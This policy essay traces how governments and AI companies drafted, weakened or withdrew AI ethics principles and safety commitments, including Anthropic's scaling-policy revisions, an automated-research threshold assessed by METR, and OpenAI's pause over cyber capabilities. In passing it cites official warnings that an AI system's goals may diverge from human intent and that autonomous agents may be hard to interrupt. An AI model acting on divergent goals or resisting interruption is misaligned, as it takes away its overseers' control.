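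Clarke thought this confusion ran through the whole document. The department wanted trust, he argued, but had not understood that trust depends on making the technology and the organisations that use it trustworthy. Like O'Neill, he wanted people to have reasons to trust. In his view, that would take a credible regulator and enforcement of at least some baseline standards. Until then, companies with dangerous products could claim that they followed government guidelines.

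### The trial with companies

The department's final text is dated 2 September 2019, but Clarke reports that people who had commented on the draft learned of it only from a news article on 7 November. That day the minister, Karen Andrews, announced that the National Australia Bank, the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and a small company, Flamingo AI, would test the principles. In the press release *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, she called high ethical standards essential "as we build Australians' trust that AI systems are safe, secure, reliable". She presented safety as something the public should believe in, and not as a question the trial would answer.

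Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the principles were "a PR move" that would not change what businesses do. He observed that no company will say its product is bad for society. He wanted the government to specify what it expected companies to do.

The Commonwealth Bank later said that, as part of the trial, it had applied the principles while designing Bill Sense, a feature of its banking app that helps customers with their bills. Its chief decision scientist called the work with the government and other businesses "incredibly valuable", according to Business Chief's *CBA is testing the federal government's AI ethics principles*. He did not name anything that the bank had changed or abandoned because of the principles. Bill Sense was also an easy case, since a system that refuses loans would have been a much harder test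 of fairness and contestability.

Later surveys give little reason to think the principles transformed Australian companies. CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), which announced a guide to putting the eight principles into practice, cites an index in which 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI ethically. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI, and the average organisation scored 44 out of 100 for its actual practices. Neither survey can show how companies would have behaved without the principles.

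### From mandatory guardrails back to guidance

In 2023, a different government reconsidered whether to legislate on AI and received over 500 submissions. The industry department, now called the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, concluded that existing regulation did not fully address the risks of AI. Earlier officials had made such gaps a condition for new rules. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses.

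In September 2024 the government published a paper proposing mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies could meanwhile follow a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which had ten guardrails. The proposal drew more than 300 submissions, according to the department's *Published responses*. If the government had enacted it, Australian developers would have had legally binding duties specific to AI, which the 2019 principles did not impose.

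On 21 October 2025 the government instead published the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which sets out six practices for responsible AI governance. On 2 December it released a National AI Plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws. The department updated its page on the 2019 principles the same day. *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* now describes them in the past tense, as having "guided businesses and governments", and explains that the new guidance "evolves" both them and the ten voluntary guardrails.

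The guidance is the third voluntary text for businesses in six years. The department calls it "updated and simplified", and its six practices for organisations may well be more useful to a manager than the principles' eight ideals for "AI systems". But a company that ignores the guidance faces no greater penalty than one that ignored the principles.

The principles have lasted longer inside the government. In June 2024 Australia's federal, state and territory governments based the *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) on them and again described public trust as essential to realising AI's potential. The APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for public servants, still describes them in the present tense. Governments can tell public servants to follow a voluntary text, so the principles may have constrained officials more than they constrained the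 companies the department mainly wrote them for.

Some of their vocabulary is also still used in foreign policy. *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Australian Government's response to a parliamentary inquiry, promised to promote "accountability, transparency, and inclusion" in international AI norms while making it easier for Australian industry to work across borders.

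## Do other national principles that aim at trust show the same pattern?

The European and Australian drafters both wanted public trust and dropped firm prohibitions before publishing. The United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and India have also issued principles with trust as a stated aim. American and British officials wrote theirs mainly for regulators, New Zealand wrote a charter for its government agencies to sign, and India's guidelines cover companies as well as regulators.

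### United States: firm wording for regulators

In February 2019 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules, to advise federal agencies on regulating AI. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), on 17 November. The final version contains ten principles for agencies to consider before they regulate AI outside the federal government. The first is public trust, because AI's "continued adoption and acceptance" will depend on it.

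The memo places no duty on any company, and its strictest wording protects developers. Agencies "must avoid" actions that needlessly hamper innovation, and they must not hold AI to an impossibly high standard.

| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final text, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | Executive departments and agencies | Independent regulatory agencies too |
| Risks listed under public trust | Privacy, individual rights, autonomy, civil liberties | Public health, safety and security added; "autonomy" becomes "personal choice" |
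| Public comment on new rules | Agencies "should" provide ample opportunities | Agencies "must" provide them |
| Training data | Must be good enough for the intended use | No such requirement |
| AI that lowers overall risk | Agencies should compare AI with what it replaces | Regulations "presumably should permit" it |
| Resilience | Consider methods for "guaranteeing" it | Consider methods for "providing" it |
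| Disclosure | May include saying when AI is in use | Should also be easy to understand; may be required so that people can make informed decisions |
| Communication | Give the public "appropriate trust" in AI | Promote public trust in AI |

Several of these edits match requests from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a large business federation, wanted independent agencies to follow the memo. It also asked OMB to replace the word "guarantee", to make agencies state a clear public need before regulating, and to favour technology-neutral rules. OMB did all of this. The Chamber and Google (2020) both wanted agencies to count the risks of not using AI. Google gave the example of inspecting wind turbines, where a drone can spare a worker a dangerous climb. These matches don't prove the comments caused the edits, because OMB already favoured light regulation and had made a similar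 comparison in its draft.

Civil society was less successful. EPIC (2020), a privacy organisation, asked OMB to cover the government's own use of AI and to prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", which means giving each person a single overall score. OMB left government use outside the memo and added neither prohibition.

The sentence on training data is the clearest example of a risk that OMB dropped. The Chamber had asked only for a flexible definition of "sufficient quality", but OMB deleted the requirement, along with a separate remark that poor data can change a system's risks and benefits. OMB kept and expanded other technical material, though officials may have thought this point too technical for a list of principles.

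The change from "appropriate trust" to promoting trust is small but significant, because appropriate trust leaves room for distrust and is close to what O'Neill recommends. Google had warned that "unfounded fears" could hold the technology back, and had urged agencies to highlight AI's benefits to society. Still, OMB kept its instruction that agencies describe uncertainties about both good and bad outcomes, so it wasn't asking them to advertise AI.

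Other edits made the memo stricter. In the section on public trust, OMB added that regulation that reduces accidents can increase trust and so help the industry grow, and that rules may be needed to protect people's privacy. The draft described biased decisions mainly as a threat to "public trust and confidence". The final text adds that they may break anti-discrimination law.

OMB's treatment of more distant dangers is mixed. Its draft memo expressly excluded "strong" AI, meaning systems that might be conscious, match human abilities or improve themselves. The final memo still focuses on narrow AI but no longer mentions strong AI. But both versions include an appendix warning that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". This suggests that OMB was not determined to hide alarming risks, although few members of the public read appendices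 on federal rulemaking.

OMB's desire for less regulation explains the memo's softer passages better than a consensus rule or haste does. OMB openly called AI innovation and growth "a high priority". It included some safeguards partly to build trust, but limited them mainly to promote growth. A consensus rule is a weak explanation because one office issued the memo, though other White House offices helped to write it. Haste is also a weak explanation because the memo appeared nearly 21 months after an order that had allowed 180 days, according to FedScoop (2020).

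The memo required agencies to send plans to OMB by May 2021 and to publish them. By October 2024, only 12% of covered agencies had published one, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. A new president had taken office four months before the deadline, which probably explains much of the neglect. The Stanford researchers found that agencies complied much better with later AI mandates.

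In December 2025 OMB again appealed to trust in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and vendors to supply documentation. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* describes the result as the federal government's most significant AI regulation so far, though a limited one. Unlike the 2020 principles, the memo's principles affect what companies must do to win a contract.

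The kind of bias that concerned OMB also changed, from discrimination in 2020 to political slant in December 2025. OMB's earlier 2025 memos on government AI had dropped the emphasis on algorithmic bias and environmental impact, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. Two administrations that both say they want trust can name different risks, because each has to decide whose distrust to address.

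### New Zealand: a government asks for trust in itself

New Zealand's charter covers the government's own algorithms. After a 2018 review of how agencies used them, officials released a draft, the *Algorithm Charter* (2019) from Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. It would commit agencies to using algorithms fairly, ethically and transparently. *Charter helps to increase government algorithm transparency* (2019), also from Stats NZ, presents the draft as a response to "growing calls for more transparency".

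Building trust was also part of the charter's purpose. Stats NZ's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) links the charter to officials' work on "Building public trust in Government use of data". Officials also asked the public whether the draft increased their confidence in how the government uses algorithms. The question appears in *Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020), a submission by InternetNZ, the non-profit that runs the country's .nz domain.

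New Zealand's draft algorithm charter had ten commitments. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies* (2019) reports that agencies would explain how algorithms inform significant decisions, or explain why they couldn't, for instance because of national security. They would also take account of the views of affected communities, including Pacific islanders and people with disabilities.

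The main dispute was over which algorithms the charter should cover. The draft applied only to "operational" algorithms, broadly those that inform decisions about people. Many respondents, especially groups that campaign for open government and public rights, wanted to remove this restriction, and officials extended the revised charter to all algorithms. Stats NZ's *Aide memoire Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter* (2020) reports that some agencies then said the wider scope was unworkable and that they would not sign.

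The agencies had a point, since a formula in a spreadsheet is an algorithm too. But officials who wanted public confidence listened to the public and proposed a broader commitment, which doesn't fit the idea that wanting trust makes drafters timid. The organisations that would have to keep the commitment resisted it, and they complained about the practical burden rather than about alarming anyone.

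A complaint from the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties (NZCCL, 2019) fits the pattern better. The council argued that readers could easily misinterpret the government's 2018 report on its algorithms. The report implied that the police had no facial recognition or similar systems, when they were deploying their second. The council was also concerned that the government had issued a draft charter in 2019 instead of an improved report. A list of the algorithms in use would have let people judge for themselves rather than rely on a promise in a charter.

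Māori respondents wanted more than transparency. Te Mana Raraunga (2020), a network that advocates Māori control over Māori data, saw a "critical need" to uphold Māori rights and interests when the government uses algorithms. Its principles begin with authority over data, which an agency can deny people even if it fully explains its decisions to them.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry assessed the charter's first year in *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). Its subjects included agencies' capability, their engagement with Māori as partners under the Treaty of Waitangi, and public awareness. The independent researcher johnielb, in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, traces what happened to three of its suggestions:

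- **An oversight body.** There is no public sign that the government considered one. It has an expert panel on AI, but the panel has no powers of oversight.
- **A register of algorithms, updated every year.** Officials have promised a central AI register by 2027.
- **Research on citizen participation and public trust.** The government shelved a report on the subject and dissolved the council responsible for it.

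It seems more likely that officials lost interest in the charter's follow-up as a whole than that they cared only about appearing trustworthy, which would have given them good reason to keep measuring trust. The delay to the register matters most, because without a register outsiders can't easily tell which systems the promises should apply to.

### United Kingdom: frightening risks, postponed duties

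In March 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Existing regulators were to apply them within their own sectors. National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes AI White Paper* (2023) lists growth and greater public trust in AI among the policy's three objectives.

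The principles had no legal force of their own. Donelan (2023), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the framework would begin on a non-statutory basis so that the government could respond quickly to advances in AI. After this trial period, the government expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. This duty would have required regulators to consider the principles but not to reach any particular decision.

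The consultation lasted 12 weeks and produced 359 usable submissions. The largest group of respondents was 132 businesses, trade unions and associations, while only 28 submissions came from charities and campaign groups. The government responded in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

| Subject | What respondents told the government | What the government decided in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
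| Coverage | Over half thought the principles would cover the key risks if implemented well; some wanted human rights and sustainability added | No additions, because existing law already protects these values |
| Redress | Most found the current routes inadequate; some wanted an AI ombudsman | Regulators would clarify existing routes; work on liability would continue |
| Duty on regulators | Most agreed that it would clarify and strengthen their mandates | No rush to legislate; the government would evaluate whether the duty was necessary |
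| Transparency | A majority backed a requirement to say when organisations use AI | More study for companies; a disclosure standard became mandatory for government departments |

The government's response on redress is the weakest. Respondents said that people often can't tell when AI has harmed them, and that litigation costs too much for many of those who can. Clearer guidance on existing routes would help with neither problem. The government made redress one of its five principles but left in place the arrangements that most respondents considered inadequate.

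Its reason for omitting human rights is also unconvincing. British law already protects people from many forms of discrimination, yet the principles included fairness. The government may simply have wanted a short list.

DSIT repeated that it "anticipated" legislating for the duty after the trial period, but in the next paragraph it promised only to evaluate whether legislation was needed. It had some grounds for caution, since nearly a quarter of respondents said that regulators would need more resources, and others feared that a rushed duty could disrupt innovation and trust. But even those respondents mostly recommended reviewing the duty later, not abandoning it. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found "very little movement" from the original proposals.

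The government was much less reassuring about the dangers of AI itself, which suggests that it wanted to do more than calm the public. In its 2024 response, it warned that criminals could use a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. It asked how people could interrupt AI agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It also promised work on biosecurity and on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals in line with human intentions.

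The timing helps to explain this candour. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and ministers wanted the country to lead the world in safe AI. Warnings about advanced systems supported that ambition and put little burden on British companies. The government made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, and wrote that all countries would eventually need some mandatory measures. But it would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". On the 0-to-3 scale applied to the European and Australian drafts, a warning that imposes no duty scores 1, however vivid.

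That government lost power in July 2024 without introducing the duty on regulators. Donelan had cited support for its approach from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can welcome a frank discussion of future risks when the government hasn't yet decided what it will require of them.

### India: trust and innovation in one list

India's guidelines list trust first among their seven principles and "Innovation over Restraint" third, so their priorities are more explicit than those in the other three texts. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), the drafters adapted the list from a framework that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had written for AI in finance. The Reserve Bank supervises the banks it advises and can penalise them, but the general guidelines don't extend that supervision to the rest of the economy.

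On 6 January 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened a consultation on an earlier version of its AI governance guidelines (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines*, 2025). A new committee formed in July wrote the final version. A news report republished by LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), calls this version a "significantly changed revision".

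The guidelines did not aim to place new limits on developers either before or after the changes. The January text already promoted self-regulation, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), and in November the ministry's most senior official, S. Krishnan, said the focus was on using existing laws. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025) reports that Krishnan also stressed that the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation for the time being.

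SCC Online's *MeitY launches India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists the committee's seven members. The chairman, Balaraman Ravindran, was a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The others were a ministry official who also ran the government's AI development programme, two fellows of the government's policy think tank, a Microsoft researcher, a law-firm partner, and the co-founder of a software-industry think tank. None represented a consumer or civil rights organisation. It is unsurprising that a committee with these members would prefer innovation, but its membership doesn't show that anyone argued for a limit and lost.

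At the launch, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said that the principle defining the spirit of the framework was "Do No Harm", though none of the seven principles has that name. He also emphasised "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can try out new products, and a flexible system for reducing risks. Australia's officials had dropped "Do no harm" as a heading, while Sood used it to describe an Indian text that ranks innovation above restraint.

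Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, later interpreted the text more strictly, saying that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems and take a proportionate approach based on risk and evidence. The guidelines create no new prohibitions, so they can't themselves forbid a company to sell a dangerous product. Existing laws may well stop some of these products, but his assurance depends on whether those laws cover the harm and whether officials enforce them.

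"Innovation over Restraint" is an awkward phrase if the only goal is to calm the public, because it puts worried readers' caution second. It makes more sense as a message to companies and investors, especially as India was about to host an international AI summit in February 2026. The EU's experts had also wanted willing suppliers and customers, and India's committee stated both aims explicitly.

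### Where the claim fits worst

New Zealand is the strongest counterexample to the claim that drafters who seek trust play down risks. Its officials asked whether their text increased confidence, were told it was too narrow, and proposed widening it. They were also the only drafters of the four who were not mainly trying to help an AI industry grow. The United States, Britain and India sought both trust and growth, and their officials mostly cited innovation to defend their refusals to add limits. This suggests that seeking growth weakens such texts more than seeking trust does. A single exception can't establish that, particularly since New Zealand's government had no private developers it might offend.

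Britain fits the claim poorly for a different reason. The claim implies that drafters will play down alarming risks, but British ministers emphasised them while postponing the legal duty.

Aiming for trust can also lead officials to address more risks in a document. New Zealand's charter grew out of public complaints about opacity. OMB justified disclosure partly by its effect on public confidence, and named discrimination as a risk partly because it undermines trust. In Britain, respondents argued that transparency was essential to trust, and the government made disclosure compulsory for its own departments. People already worried about secret and unfair decisions, so officials who wanted their confidence had to address both.

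These governments were much less willing to give anyone outside government or the company a new way to enforce the promise. OMB added no ban on secret profiling, New Zealand has no oversight body for its charter, Britain didn't create an ombudsman, and India relied on laws it already had.

| | United States | New Zealand | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Public trust, to support adoption and growth | Fair and transparent government algorithms; public confidence | Growth and public trust | Trust as a foundation, with innovation over restraint |
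| Changes during drafting | More safety and disclosure; stronger presumption in favour of AI; data-quality rule cut | Revised draft extended from operational to all algorithms | Five principles kept; statutory duty put off | New committee substantially revised a text that already favoured self-regulation |
| Missing or softened | Secret profiling, single scores for people, poor training data | Police facial recognition obscured in the 2018 report; no oversight body | Human rights left to existing law; weak answer on redress | No new legal limits on high-risk systems |
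| What happened next | Few agencies published plans; a 2025 memo tied trust to contract terms | First-year review; trust research shelved; register promised by 2027 | Government left office without introducing the duty | Minister denied that high-risk AI could be deployed without restriction |

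## What happens to a company's principles when keeping them becomes costly?

The governments in the earlier cases mostly softened their principles before publishing them. A company can also soften its principles afterwards, because it needs nobody's permission to change them. A promise may be easy to keep for years, until a contract, a competitor or a more capable model makes it hard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have each reached that point with a published promise.

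### Google's promise about weapons

In early 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In April thousands of its employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and in May dozens resigned, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures. Google decided not to renew the contract. It published its AI principles days after confirming this, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

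Pichai set out seven goals, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. He called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *The 4 types of AI Google says it won't develop*). Pichai (2018) also wrote in *Google 的AI*, the Chinese version of the announcement, that Google would adapt its approach as it learned from experience.

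Google wrote its AI principles to repair trust, especially among its own staff, but still named the two most alarming uses of its technology, weapons and surveillance. The protest had already made both public, so leaving them out would not have reassured anyone.

Kelleher's headline correctly described the pledge as vague. Newsio's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) quotes the weapons clause, which covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, so a Google lawyer could have argued that the clause allowed Project Maven. The surveillance clause depended on "internationally accepted norms", which governments disagree about. Google named an addressee and some forbidden acts but provided no outside check or penalty. The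 external council that might have provided a check lasted nine days in 2019.

Still, in October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. Google also lacked the government certifications for some of the work, which may have been a less flattering reason to withdraw.

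### What Google changed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) found that the list of excluded applications was still online on 30 January. The last column below uses the scale from 0 (omitted risk) to 3 (prohibition).

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
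| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | Not mentioned | 3 to 0 |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue surveillance that violates accepted norms | Not mentioned | 3 to 0 |
| Overall harm | Google will not pursue technologies likely to cause it; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | 2 to 2 |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Human oversight and due diligence should align with them | 3 to 2 |

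Google deleted the whole list, but parts of it survived elsewhere. The clause on overall harm had always allowed the company to weigh harms against benefits, so little of it was lost. The clause on human rights became a matter of procedure. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the new promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". This is harder for outsiders to check than a ban on weapons, because they can hardly tell whether oversight within Google was appropriate. Only the clauses on weapons and surveillance disappeared altogether, and these were the subjects of the 2018 protest.

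When reporters asked Google why it had changed its AI principles, a spokesperson sent them a company blog post. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the post's main argument, that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values like freedom and equality. This is a serious argument for selling AI to democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped the clause on surveillance, since a democracy that respects human rights has no need for surveillance that violates accepted norms. Google could also have allowed defensive military work and kept a narrower ban, for example on weapons that choose their own targets.

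Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but the market had also changed before the election could have affected policy. In late 2024 Anthropic made a deal with the defence contractor Palantir, and OpenAI made one with Anduril, which builds military drones. If Google had kept its promise, it would have left a growing business to its closest competitors.

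In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the organization's researcher Matt Mahmoudi said that Google had set a "dangerous precedent". EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) relays the complaint that the new language is vague enough to permit military and surveillance work. Parul Koul, a Google engineer who led a union of its workers, told reporters that employees had long felt the company "should not be in the business of war", according to AlterNet. The same feeling among employees changed Google's decision in 2018, but not in 2025.

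### OpenAI's ban on military customers

OpenAI made a smaller change a year before Google. Its usage policies, which bind its customers, had banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the policies, removing "military and warfare" but keeping a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons, as The Intercept reported that month. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

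OpenAI kept the ban on weapons that Google later gave up, and its example of safer software is reasonable, because few people would object to that. But the old wording was much easier to check, because anyone can tell whether a customer is an army, while people may disagree about whether logistics software for an army harms anyone. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

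### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frontier safety frameworks are meant to constrain developers more than lists of principles do, because the developer states in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

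What the company promised to do if its safeguards weren't ready has changed considerably.

| Version | Promise about pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if capabilities outrun the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards; fewer fixed tests |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Same promise; some revised thresholds and a narrower security standard |
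| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same, with a revised threshold for automated AI research |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original sentence, under which the system only "implicitly requires" Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In 2024, Anthropic kept the substance of this duty but gave itself more room, for instance by extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

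Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy is a small example of a company weakening a promise when it had to keep it. Anthropic stopped requiring its third safety level to protect against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first put that level into effect. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argues in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the biological danger comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that few employees are capable of stealing one. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion well before it had to meet the standard.

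The break came with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far and contrast with the old commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. It also said that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

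Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It was better to withdraw the promise openly than to weaken it without saying so. The company was equally frank about its commercial reasons. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that it told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition". But competition was already intense in 2023, and the promise was valuable because Anthropic might lose its position by keeping it. In the new policy, the company admitted that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen", which means it rewrote the promise before having to keep it.

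People disagree about whether Anthropic misled anyone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the company had bound itself to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that Anthropic employees had used exactly that image more than a dozen times and had urged outsiders to hold the company to the policy. The right to revise a policy is a weak defence if staff were telling people that the commitment was firmer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the commitment broken, and that some had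 stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. It will delay as needed if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that all such competitors can show their own models are safe, until it matches them. Both conditions are hard to satisfy while several companies are close in capability. The 2024 version required Anthropic to make a positive case that its models were far from a threshold, so uncertainty favoured caution, whereas uncertainty about competitors now releases it from the promise to delay.

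In exchange, Anthropic offered more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months. It promises outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These commitments make it easier for outsiders to see a danger, but don't oblige the company to stop.

### Measuring a threshold of two

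One of the thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic will consider it met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI brings about "dramatic acceleration". Acceleration counts as dramatic if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the models' effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

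Anthropic revised this definition in July, a month before its August risk report, specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI was helping enormously but overall progress was constant or slowing. But the July wording also covers acceleration that the company only expects, and Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met on this basis.

In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators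 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also argued that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

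The August sentence matched the company's best estimate. Anthropic left out its doubt about that estimate, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Drafters of principles soften a risk by weakening a verb, whereas here the softening came from presenting an uncertain number as settled. Anthropic may simply have wanted a short summary. A wish to escape scrutiny is a poor explanation, because from 12 August it gave METR internal data and interviews that METR said exceeded its expectations. The company was also preparing to sell shares, but that could have been a motive to either overstate or understate progress, since faster progress attracts both investors and regulators.

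METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as development at around twice the pace of a year earlier. More specifically, most of METR's team thought that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

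The same week, in the filing that American companies submit before selling shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

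Cotra also explains why AI has already transformed the work inside the laboratory by the time the company's measure reaches two, which makes a doubling a late warning. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.

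Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. It now obliges the company to inform others much more than to pause. Anthropic had planned security projects, fuller records of its development work and outside review for models this capable, but under the 2026 policy only the two promises about competitors could force a delay.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a company will accept delays to keep its own safety standards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its systems after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. In early August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical"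 cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI chose to slow down at an awkward time. Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, and both companies were preparing to sell shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the pause by citing an old promise that the company would act if capabilities got ahead of safety.

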